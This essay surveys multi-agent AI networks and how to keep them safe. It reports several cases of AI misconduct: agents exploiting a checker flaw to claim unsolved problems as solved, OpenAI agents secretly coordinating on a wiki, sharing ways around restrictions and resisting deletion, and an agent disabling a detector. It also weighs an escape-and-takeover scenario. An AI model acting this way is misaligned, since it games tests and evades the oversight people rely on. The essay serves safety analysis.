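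The agents in the shared world couldn't talk or copy code, so neither can explain that difference. They could only see what others had built and respond to it. The shared world was likely to have some advantage anyway, since many agents built it and only one built each isolated world. But comparing it with the best of 100 isolated worlds favoured isolation.

*SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary by the technology research and advisory firm Envisioning, adds that most reuse of technology began when an agent observed a device rather than heard about one from another agent. Isolated agents could still compete when the aim was to build the single best device. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes a similar conclusion from the paper itself, that interaction helps most when success depends on building and maintaining many technologies together.

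This seems to conflict with Weng and colleagues' result, in which sharing produced a much better single agent. The results probably differ because a coding agent can hold many tools at once, so one program can combine improvements from 17 earlier ones. There are fewer improvements to combine if a device's performance depends mainly on one good design.

### When working together makes systems worse

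However, some systems that do well alone do badly together. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone, using two maps that each hid about half the cells but together showed the whole maze. Two copies of the model then received one map each and had to agree on every move. Almost all the models did worse in pairs, although each pair had the same information as the single model. Performance tended to drop most for smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

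Many of the failures came from misunderstandings. In one run, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. The mistake was easy to miss because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), look the same in either order.

The order in which the models communicated also affected the results. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale from 0 (no progress towards the goal) to 1 (goal reached). A single opening message from o3 helped two weaker models considerably, because it set out how to describe the maze. Bringing o3 in later helped less, probably because it tended to adopt the conventions already in use.

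Davidson and colleagues point out that specialised agents need help from others more often, so a network of specialists depends heavily on the skill these models lacked. But the researchers deliberately gave the models no common format. The retailer could define the contents of a forecast message once, which should prevent many such errors. Weng and colleagues' agents likewise shared fixed kinds of records and didn't need to agree on anything.

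Developers have since begun to train models for teamwork. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Large teams can succeed, but 10,000 agents also use far more computing than one, so the result doesn't show how much sharing contributed.

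Recent models can still coordinate badly. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the group gave up many of its ambitious plans. Four agents then spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

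In another game in the same series, a bug stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents found workarounds and shared them, while several agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 decided that breaking blocks was impossible. These are anecdotes from a few games, with no comparison to agents working alone, but they suggest that the value of sharing depends a lot on what the agents tell each other.

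### How far mutual improvement can go

Specialised tools can help each other without exchanging any code. Suppose one tool designs computer chips and another speeds up software. Faster chips let the software tool test more edits, and faster software lets the chip tool try more designs. If a 1% gain in chips leads to a gain of *a*% in software, and a 1% gain in software leads to a gain of *b*% in chips, then each gain in chips eventually produces another that is *r* = *ab* times as large. This is a loop gain, as in the book prices, but here it multiplies improvements. After a first gain of *g*, the total is

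*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + *gr*³ + … = *g* / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.625, *r* is 0.5. A first gain of 10% then leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which add up to 20% in total. The tools end up with twice the gain that the first improvement would have brought by itself, and most of it arrives within a few rounds.

The closer *r* is to 1, the more a small increase in it raises the total. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total from 20% to 25%, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 100% to 200%. If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds another 10% and the total grows without limit. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

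In practice, *r* is unlikely to stay constant, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Growth can therefore level off even if *r* is above 1 for a while. For example, if *r* starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.1 each round, the gains are 10%, 11%, 11%, 9.9%, 7.9% and so on, for a total of about 61%.

The formula also leaves out time. A software edit may take hours to test, while a new chip takes far longer to design and manufacture. The loop can't run faster than its slowest step, so two tools with a high *r* could still improve slowly.

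Existing experiments give only weak clues about *r*. In Lee and colleagues' work, the judges preferred the first new model to the original 53.9% of the time, and the second new model to the first 60.8% of the time. The higher second figure could mean the gains were growing, but a preference rate doesn't measure the size of an improvement, these figures cover only three tasks, and both coding scores fell slightly in each cycle. The hyperagents, by contrast, levelled off within a few hundred rounds, as they would if *r* were below 1.

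### AlphaEvolve and the computers it runs on

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, is a real example of such a loop. It uses language models to improve code, including code that helps train and run Google's Gemini models.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the procedure. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (code that scores each attempt). AlphaEvolve then runs a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but it keeps only the best correct versions, and it edits programs other than its own scaffold.

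*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists three results that affect Google's computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster on average.
- A change to the design of an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, removed unnecessary logic.

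The 23% speedup applies to one component, which now takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time. That is 19% less time for that component, but if it used to take up 5% of training, total training time would fall by only about 0.9%.

The 0.7% figure allows a rough estimate of *r*. Suppose Google spreads the recovered computing evenly over all its work, including AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve's discoveries increase in proportion to its computing. If the next round would have saved another 0.7% anyway, the additional computing raises that saving by 0.7% of 0.7%, or about 0.005 percentage points. This makes *r* about 0.007, and the total gain is 0.705% instead of 0.7%. Giving all the recovered computing to AlphaEvolve would have a larger effect, but Google could move that much computing there without waiting for a saving.

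The loop could be much stronger if the savings led to a better model. Cheaper training lets Google train a more capable Gemini for the same money, and a more capable Gemini would probably suggest better code. The three results measure only how cheaply and quickly the computers do their work, which is little evidence of how capable the next model will be.

AlphaEvolve is highly capable and changes software that its own underlying models depend on, but each round of improvement has to wait until someone chooses the next piece of code and writes an evaluator that can score it reliably. Eric Drexler, who has written about automated AI research, expects progress to come more from many specialised tools like AlphaEvolve than from a single system that rewrites itself.

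## Could a network of single-task systems gain general abilities or goals of its own?

Drexler's expectation is part of a larger theory of how general AI could arise. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a large enough collection of specialised AI systems could match a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. None of the systems would need to be generally intelligent or able to rewrite itself. He called this Comprehensive AI Services.

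### Services that build services

In Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a service is an AI system that does a limited task with limited time and resources. A very good translation service may need to know a lot about engineering and history, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

Any fixed list of services leaves some tasks uncovered. Drexler answers that building a new service is also a task, so a service can do it. If the retailer wanted to detect fake product reviews and had no suitable service, a building service could train a new system or combine existing ones. The collection can therefore handle any task it can build a service for.

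The same idea explains how the collection could improve. Researchers develop AI by choosing a problem, deciding which solutions to search through, writing an objective and running the search. Services could take over these steps one by one. Services that improve the basic methods would also improve the development services, much as the computers that run AlphaEvolve benefit from the savings it finds. The technology as a whole would improve itself, although no system would edit its own code. At the retailer, a separate service would build each new version of the code optimiser, so the old version would not evaluate its replacement.

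Drexler also argued that such a collection would not necessarily act like a single agent with one goal, even if each member had consistent preferences. Suppose the retailer's three systems vote on versions A, B and C of a pricing program.

| System | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | A | B | C |
| Price setter | B | C | A |
| Code optimiser | C | A | B |

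A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. But the cycle depends on how the group decides. If the retailer gave the code optimiser the final say, the group's choices would follow the code optimiser's preferences.

### Would people build agents anyway?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) doubted that a collection of services could compete with a general system, partly because many tasks are hard to divide. Someone writing about a difficult idea, for example, keeps revising their understanding of it as they write, so understanding and writing could not be split between two services. People also use much the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, training one system to do all their jobs would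 probably be cheaper than training each service separately.

Shah noted that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that people assembled from separate parts. Shah therefore expected services to come first and a general agent to outperform them later.

Another objection is that customers may want a system with broader goals. If a chief executive can no longer improve on the advice of an AI strategy service, the firm can save time by letting the service decide. The firm might then combine its services and give the resulting system an open-ended goal, such as increasing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

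Even without such a goal, some part of the collection has to decide which services to use for an unfamiliar task. This could require broad knowledge and long-term planning, so the coordinator might be the kind of agent the design was meant to avoid. Drexler could divide the coordinator into smaller services too, but then Ngo's doubt about performance would apply to it.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai argued that someone would assemble an agent from services as soon as the services were good enough, leaving people little time to use the services to prepare defences against such agents. Dai also gave the example of a service that plans a cure for cancer. The service stops when the plan is complete, but the plan could include deceiving people who might block the plan. Shah replied that the danger would at least be in a plan, where it should be easier to find.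 This helps only if someone checks the plan before another system carries it out.

Drexler returned to the theory in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, which weakened his argument that they would be more complicated to build than a set of services. But he still saw no good reason to prefer general agents. People could give a general model a narrow job through training or a prompt, so general ability made specialised services easier to provide.

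That describes most of the agents at work in 2026 quite well. It also loses much of the safety the original theory offered, because an assigned role limits a system much less than a lack of ability does. Drexler recognised this danger and wrote that language models could readily play the part of an agent with harmful aims.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Drexler was partly recommending a way to build AI. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how something similar could happen without anyone planning it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Under the paper's patchwork AGI hypothesis, this level of ability first appears in a network of agents that each fall short of it.

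In one example, four agents produce a financial report. One divides up the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage this division of labour. The most capable general model is too expensive for most jobs, so firms will choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers will produce specialised agents to meet the demand. Common protocols would let agents find each other and hand over work. If connecting agents remains difficult and expensive, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will take longer to emerge. The network could also include people paid to do narrow tasks that agents can't. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such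 a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives.

The change could be gradual, as agents add skills one at a time, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better way of assigning tasks. A modest improvement in coordination could have a large effect. For example, if a job needs 20 hand-overs between agents and each succeeds with probability *q*, the whole job succeeds with probability *q*<sup>20</sup>.

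| Success rate of each hand-over | Success rate of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the reliability of each hand-over from 90% to 98% makes the whole job more than five times as likely to succeed, even though no agent has gained a skill. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. A network that could detect and repeat failed hand-overs would succeed more often at every level of reliability.

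A network could reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, because there would be no single new system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching whether groups of agents routinely solve problems in many subjects that no member can solve alone. They would also track how hard those problems are and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. Moltbook would not have shown this last sign, because so few of its agents' interactions went both ways.

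### What strong general models change

The hypothesis rests partly on the weaknesses of individual models in late 2025. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no model came close to the full range of human abilities, and that most could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours or more. Models have since improved a great deal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. General language models drove this progress, so a patchwork of narrow systems now looks less likely to reach general intelligence first.

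Groups of general models may still matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on one mathematics problem in September 2026 resembled such a collective more than a network of specialists.

The rise of general models also makes the main proposed sign of patchwork AGI, a group doing tasks that no member can do alone, harder to interpret. Suppose a group can do 90 of 100 kinds of task, and its narrow members, each working alone, can do 60 of those between them. The other 30 depend on the group. If general agents that can each do the same 85 alone replace the narrow members, only 5 depend on the group, even though the group is as capable as before. A fair test also gives the single agent as much time and computing power as the group. Otherwise, the group may seem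 to have a special ability when it only has more resources.

The cost argument for specialised models is also weaker, though it still holds in some cases. Suppose the retailer pays 10 cents to have a general model check a product review, and a specialised model would do it for 1 cent but cost $20,000 to build. The specialised model would pay for itself after about 222,000 reviews. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. If both prices fell at that rate, after two years the specialised model would save only about half a cent per review and would need about 3.6 million reviews to pay for itself. Fewer jobs would then justify a specialised model, although a large retailer might still have enough reviews, and cheaper programming could lower the cost of building one.

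The network was also not very dense when Tomašev and colleagues wrote, because few of the leading agents supported a common protocol for messaging each other.

### When roles form by themselves

Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, describes mathematically how better coordination could suddenly change a group. The model starts with pairs of agents that do best when they act differently. For example, two coding agents may both need to edit the same file. If both go ahead, their edits clash, and if both wait, they lose time. The table shows each agent's points, with agent 1's first.

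| | Agent 2 goes | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes | −1, −1 | 6, 2 |
| Agent 1 waits | 2, 6 | 3, 3 |

If agents have no way to decide who goes first, the best they can do in equilibrium is choose at random, which earns them an average of 2.5 points each. If one always goes and the other always waits, they average 4 points, so having roles raises the average by 1.5.

In the model, each agent has a record of how often it has gone ahead or waited recently. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of the difference between their records, and goes if its own record appears to lean more towards going. That action then pushes its record further in the same direction. Small chance differences therefore either fade or grow into lasting roles, depending on the loop gain. For a single kind of task of standard strength, it is

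Λ = (β/γ) × √(2*T*/π) × (1 − ρ)/σ

Here β is how strongly actions change an agent's record, γ is how quickly the record fades, and *T* is the number of readings an agent takes before it acts. σ is the noise in each reading, and ρ is how similar the records of paired agents tend to be, where 0 means random pairing.

Λ is 0.80 when β equals γ, each agent takes one reading, pairing is random and the noise is 1. At that value, any differences between agents die away. If the company running the platform cuts the noise to 0.75 by making the records clearer, Λ rises to 1.06 and the agents begin to split into those that usually go and those that usually wait. Pairing agents with opposite records could instead double Λ to 1.60. Neither change makes any agent more capable, so testing the agents one at a time would not detect the difference.

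For one kind of task, the split widens gradually once Λ passes 1. On a platform with many kinds of task, each kind has its own threshold, and roles usually form for one kind after another. But if all the kinds are equally strong in the model, they cross their thresholds together and roles form across the whole platform at once.

Someone with access to the platform's records could get some warning as Λ approaches the threshold. Below it, the variance of random differences between agents is proportional to 1/(1 − Λ), so it is 5 times its level without feedback when Λ is 0.8 and 20 times when Λ is 0.95. The person watching could respond only if the change were slow enough.

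This is theory supported by simulations of simple agents, and Puelma Touzel has not tested it on language models. It assumes that the records are honest, and Puelma Touzel warns that language models may depart from ideal choices in ways the theory doesn't capture. The step from roles to general intelligence is also weak. Puelma Touzel treats the group with stable roles as the collective in the patchwork hypothesis, but two coding agents that take turns perfectly still can't translate Greek if neither could before. Roles help a group use the skills it has, and produce a new ability only when the task requires combining those skills.

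Language-model agents sometimes take on different roles without instructions. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems. They had a public board, private messages and a library of accepted solutions, and their instructions forbade cheating. In the first 57 minutes they solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked solutions, and within another 27 minutes the group had recorded the remaining 34 as solved.

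| Role that emerged | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it after seeing others succeed | 5% |
| Refused and reported or protested against it | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

The objectors could not stop the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel and the objectors could not remove false solutions. The agents shared a model and a basic task, so their different roles presumably came from chance and from what each agent had seen. This was a single run, and the researchers applied the role categories to it, so the run does not test Puelma Touzel's threshold.

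It does show another reason why tests of single agents can miss group behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw. Testing ten agents separately would miss it about 90% of the time, but at least one agent in a group of 100 would find it about 63% of the time. If the agents share their solutions, the whole group can then use it.

### New abilities and new goals

A group can gain a new ability without gaining a new goal. Hammond and colleagues distinguish the two using termites. A colony can build a mound but one termite cannot, so mound-building is an emergent capability. A group can also have a goal without having a mind, in the sense that the goal predicts what the group does. The goal of building a mound predicts a colony's behavior quite well, though it would make little sense to say that one termite has this goal.

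In one example of a dangerous capability, one narrow chemistry tool plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third makes new compounds. If someone connects them so that the results of each attempt guide the next, they might design dangerous chemicals that no single tool could design alone. The loop lets the combined system learn from earlier attempts, but its goal could still come entirely from the person who connected the tools.

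There is experimental evidence that AI systems can do things together that they can't do alone. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues in which a person divided a harmful programming task between two language models. The more capable model refused openly harmful requests, and the less restricted one lacked the skill to do the task. Each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone and 43% together, though here too a person supplied the goal.

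The example of an emergent goal is a group of moderation bots on a social network, each meant either to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. Together they might steadily push users towards certain political views, although no one programmed any of them to do so.

This could also be an ordinary side effect. One way to tell would be to block the main route by which the bots were changing opinions, for example by stopping them from promoting a certain kind of post. If opinions then stopped changing, assuming a goal would add little to the explanation. If the bots produced the same change by other means, assuming a goal would predict their behaviour better than a list of side effects would. The book-pricing programs from 2011 would show no sign of a goal under this test, because a price cap would have stopped the rise.

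Groups of language models can develop tendencies of their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions research in which such groups settled on shared conventions without central direction and developed strong collective biases. These biases can help predict what a group will do, but they are much weaker evidence of a goal than the group adapting when something gets in its way.

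In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models, nor of any case that posed an obvious risk. They did know of simple robots, inspired by termites, that built large structures without central control.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

A little over a year later, a large group of OpenAI agents with separate, timed tasks that involved looking things up online began to share information on the public web. Clark reports that they left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programming wiki, where they asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. According to Willison, most of the activity came in the week after June 16, when the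 agents made about 13,000 edits.

The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the agents continued and tried to preserve their messages. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and called it misalignment, meaning the agents failed to follow human intentions.

Volunteers soon found what looked like similar posts elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that one group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a few posts, and many remained unconfirmed. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe the agents on these sites were separate from those in the July attack on Hugging Face.

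In the Hugging Face incident, some of the agents had impossible tasks. Willison describes how these agents came to share the aim of making the automatic scorer pass them anyway, an aim OpenAI had not given any of them. They exchanged information about this on their message board.

Both incidents involved an emergent capability, at least in a modest sense. An agent with a few minutes to answer a question could use work that others had already done, so the group could answer questions that would have taken a lone agent too long. A class gains the same advantage by sharing answers during an exam.

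It is harder to say whether the groups had goals of their own. Each agent was trying to score well, which explains why it would read the board. That doesn't explain as well why it would post an answer, since posting takes time and directly helps only the other agents. A shared goal better explains the posting, and also why some agents in the Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to help others.

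The agents may instead have expected others to return the favour, or learned during training that cooperation brings rewards. If these agents were among the models that OpenAI trains for teamwork, their cooperation came from their developers rather than from the group.

The Hugging Face case still fits the definition of an emergent goal, because an aim that nobody had assigned predicted what many of the agents did. Each agent could also hold that aim individually, so the case does not show a group mind or an aim that existed only at the level of the group. Even so, it makes the statement by Hammond and colleagues out of date, at least about obvious risk.

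Both incidents involved general models that were narrow only in their assigned tasks. The retailer's forecaster could not have joined in, but the price setter could have if it had had permission to write somewhere that other agents read. The reports describe no agent that rewrote its own code or weights. But the boards worked as a shared memory, so what one agent wrote could change how later agents behaved.

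### Testing the "Agentic Mess" scenario

Participants in the 8th AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote the short story "Agentic Mess" to show how specialised agents might improve one another until people lost control of them. The participants call it an example, not a prediction. The story covers all four conditions, and each event in its plot can be compared with the evidence separately.

The story begins with thousands of specialised open-source agents. Other agents pass each task to the most suitable specialist, and the network outperforms large general models on many jobs. This has mostly not happened. Agents with specialised roles are common, but most of them run on large general models.

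A small team then releases an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold to raise its average benchmark score. This part has held up well, since the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents both do this within limits that people set.

When the team connects its agent to the network, the agent's scores jump because it can use other agents' tools. After that, they rise slowly. Group-Evolving Agents gives some support for the initial jump, since agents that could learn from each other's edits did better than isolated ones. The slower rise resembles how the hyperagents levelled off. But those systems worked on a few benchmarks with similar partners, and nobody has shown that a self-rewriting agent would gain as much from a large network of unrelated specialists.

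Next, the agent gets around a routine meant to stop it from running copies of itself, by treating the routine as a fault and repairing it. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly disabled a detector, possibly by accident, and Irregular's coding agent replaced its own model while making a repair. An agent could therefore remove a safeguard or change itself without wanting to escape.

In the story, copies then spread to outside servers, a step for which the evidence is much weaker. The agents on the wiki left messages, not copies of themselves. A copied scaffold is also of little use without a model to run it. If it relied on a closed model, the provider could cut off its access, as providers do in the story. The story's agents respond by copying medium-sized models to other servers, which would take a lot of computing power and a way to keep paying for it or hiding it.

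If copies vary, pass on their differences and multiply faster than people remove them, attempts to delete them will leave the ones that are hardest to find to produce the next generation. The artificial-life experiments show that programs can spread under these conditions without any assigned goal, but not that the conditions would hold on the internet, where security staff can also improve their methods and share them.

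In the story, some of the surviving copies begin to exchange strategies and tools. This was one of the more speculative parts when the story was published, but it became much more believable in 2026, when general agents with separate tasks found places to communicate and shared methods there. However, those agents came from one company and had similar tasks, while the copies in the story are often competitors, and most of them fight each other.

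Finally, one agent offers to repair the damage, people accept its help, and it ends up controlling most of the world's computer networks. Nothing in the 2026 incidents comes close to this. Activity on the German wiki fell sharply about a day after OpenAI apparently learned of it, because the company could stop agents it ran itself. The story's agents run on servers all over the world, so no single company could shut them down.

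## What could keep such a network safe?

A network can be unsafe even if every system in it passes its own tests. Suppose the retailer's forecaster has access to each customer's purchases, and the price setter can offer each loyalty-card holder a different price. The firm forbids charging people more because of what their purchases reveal about their health. Neither system can break this rule alone, because the forecaster doesn't set prices and the price setter has no access to purchase records. But if the forecaster starts adding notes about individual customers to its messages, the price setter could use them to charge some customers more for health reasons.

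Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts this in general terms. Let cl(*A*) be everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the abilities in *A*. If a forbidden ability *f* requires both *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, then

cl({*u*<sub>1</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>1</sub>}, cl({*u*<sub>2</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>2</sub>}, but cl({*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>}) = {*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *f*}

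Security engineers have known about such combinations for decades, as Spera acknowledges. Spera's practical contribution is a fast check that starts with the abilities present, adds every ability whose requirements are all met, and repeats until nothing new appears. The check finds *f* only if someone has listed what *f* requires. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools, and 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Joint requirements are common, though the figure doesn't show how many were dangerous.

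Testing the whole network can reveal such combinations, but the result applies only to the versions tested. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) discusses a fairly practical standard, under which the chance of a dangerous action within a set number of steps, on expected inputs, must stay below a small limit. If *n* independent test runs show no dangerous action, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the chance is below 3/*n*, so it would need 3,000 clean runs to support a limit of 0.1%. It would have to repeat those runs each time the code optimiser edited any of the three programs, which at 20 edits a week would mean 60,000 runs a week.

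No general-purpose checker can remove this burden. Franco and Gershenson prove that no program can correctly judge the safety of every agent that has unlimited memory and time. With limits on both, the problem becomes solvable but can still take impractically long. A tester who can only run the agent may have to examine

(*B* + 1)<sup>*L*</sup> + *L* − 1

situations, where *L* is the number of entries the agent can remember and *B* + 1 is the number of values each entry can take. With ten entries of ten possible values, that is just over 10 billion. These are worst cases, and an agent with a few permitted actions may be easy to check. This is a good reason to keep the retailer's systems narrow in their permissions as well as their roles.

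### Limits on modification

The most direct remedy is to control which edits take effect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends limiting what a system may change, testing changes before they take effect, requiring approval independent of whatever proposed them, and keeping records that let people trace and reverse them.

There is some evidence that retesting catches harmful changes. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an outside program that decides whether an agent may keep a new rule for its own behaviour. The program replays the failure that prompted the rule, along with up to two cases that the rule must not make worse. Of the 383 rules it rejected after these replays, 211 had fixed the original failure but worsened behaviour in the protected cases, so a test of the original failure alone would have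 admitted them. Even within this single agent, performance still declined as accepted rules accumulated, although each had passed the replays. The whole set of rules therefore needs retesting from time to time.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example close to the code optimiser's job. An agent checks its permission before every protected action, but an optimised version keeps acting where the original would stop. In the main experiment, full validation and returning to an earlier version that passed the current tests each led to completely correct programs and cut average running costs by more than 43%. The savings exclude the cost of the tests, which could be large. If no earlier version passes, the agent pauses, and people at the retailer would then have to set prices themselves.

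An edit can also pass testing even though it removes a safeguard that seems redundant. Suppose the price setter's instructions forbid raising the price of medicine during an emergency, and its current model wouldn't do so anyway. The code optimiser deletes the sentence, the test results stay the same, and the firm saves a little money. When the firm later switches to another model, the protection may be gone. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies this problem, and its comparison includes one remedy, restoring the previous safety text after every edit. The system then can't improve badly written safety text, so people have to do it.

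The optimiser also shouldn't be able to edit permissions. According to *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), creating a new ability should not bring the authority to use it. For example, the optimiser could write a tool that orders stock, but the tool couldn't access the ordering system until a person gave it permission.

If a bad edit gets through, restoring an earlier version can limit the damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording every change to an agent's library of skills so that people can quickly return to any earlier state. But the retailer can't take back goods it sold too cheaply, or a forecast that a supplier's agent has already acted on.

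Repair also has to restore everything that shapes behaviour, including memory. Tallam followed up the earlier small test with one that used two models from different companies and ten tasks. It restored the original self-description but left 50 memory entries in place. On average, the answers were still 78% as far from the originals in meaning as before the restoration for one model, and 80% for the other. The entries were general technical questions and answers, so the result may show only that any extra text shifts the answers. Repair is the least developed of these controls. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a survey that found the strongest evidence for checks on new changes and for local containment, and the weakest for repairing what later versions inherit.

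### How much people can approve

Human approval could catch edits that pass the tests but serve the wrong purpose, such as one that makes the price setter cheaper to run but worse for customers. It is slow, though. If the code optimiser proposes 200 edits a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the retailer needs 50 hours of review a day, or more than six full-time reviewers. Sending only the riskiest tenth to people would cut this to five hours, but the software that sorts the edits would need to recognise risk reliably.

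Overloaded reviewers may approve almost anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many of them reviewers catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system should slow down. That would remove some of the speed that made self-modification attractive, but rushed approval offers little protection.

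Removing people altogether has not yet been proven safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a self-modifying system can stay safe over many cycles without human input.

### What simple remedies have achieved

Shao and colleagues also tested some simple remedies for the loss of safeguards they had found. Besides telling agents to treat memories only as references, they added a reminder about safety to the workflow step that combines several answers.

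| What changed the agent | Measure | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, in a coding agent | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory, in sales, service, medicine and finance | Cases with unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow, in a coding system | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies reversed about one to two fifths of the damage. Extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from a model that had trained itself only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

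A warning about outside software had a much larger effect. When Shao and colleagues told agents to refuse projects they found unsafe, the refusal rate for projects containing hidden malicious code rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Almost a third of the malicious projects still got through. The test included only malicious projects, so it didn't measure how many harmless ones the agents would have refused.

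*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes another remedy, a warning that agents receive when they read an existing skill and write their own version. Across six models, the warning cut the main measure of a malicious skill's success from 20.3–41.8% to at most 1.8%. But it also reduced the copying of harmless helper code by as much as 11.7 percentage points, which would matter in a network that improves by sharing useful tools.

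### Halts, smaller steps and staggered updates

Even approved versions can form a bad loop. An automatic halt, often called a circuit breaker, stops systems when their behaviour leaves set bounds, even if nobody knows the cause. If Amazon had paused any listing whose price tripled within a week, the price of the book about flies would have risen from $134.97 to about $440 in about five rounds and stopped there, instead of reaching $23.7 million.

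Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels of halt, from slowing the busiest agents to pausing all non-essential activity. In an emergency, operators could also switch off the tools that agents use to modify themselves. At the retailer, that would let people test a fixed set of programs while the firm kept trading.

The best evidence for halts comes from finance. In the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause, although a single event can't show how much of the recovery the pause caused. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends halts for AI agents but doesn't report any measurements of their effects. The main drawback is false alarms, since a rule that catches a runaway price may also stop trading during a genuine holiday rush. A halt must also reach any agents to which the stopped agent has delegated work, or they may carry on without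 it.

Smaller steps can prevent some loops from running away in the first place. After the code optimiser's two edits in the earlier example, a forecasting error *e* became −1.14*e* the following week. If the forecaster moved only halfway from its old forecast to its new one each week, the error would instead become

*e*′ = 0.5*e* + 0.5 × (−1.14*e*) = −0.07*e*

and would almost vanish within a week. Averaging works because the error alternates between too high and too low. The book's price only went up, so moving halfway each time would have reduced its growth per round from 26.8% to 13.4%. That would have given people more time to notice, but only a cap or a halt would have stopped the rise.

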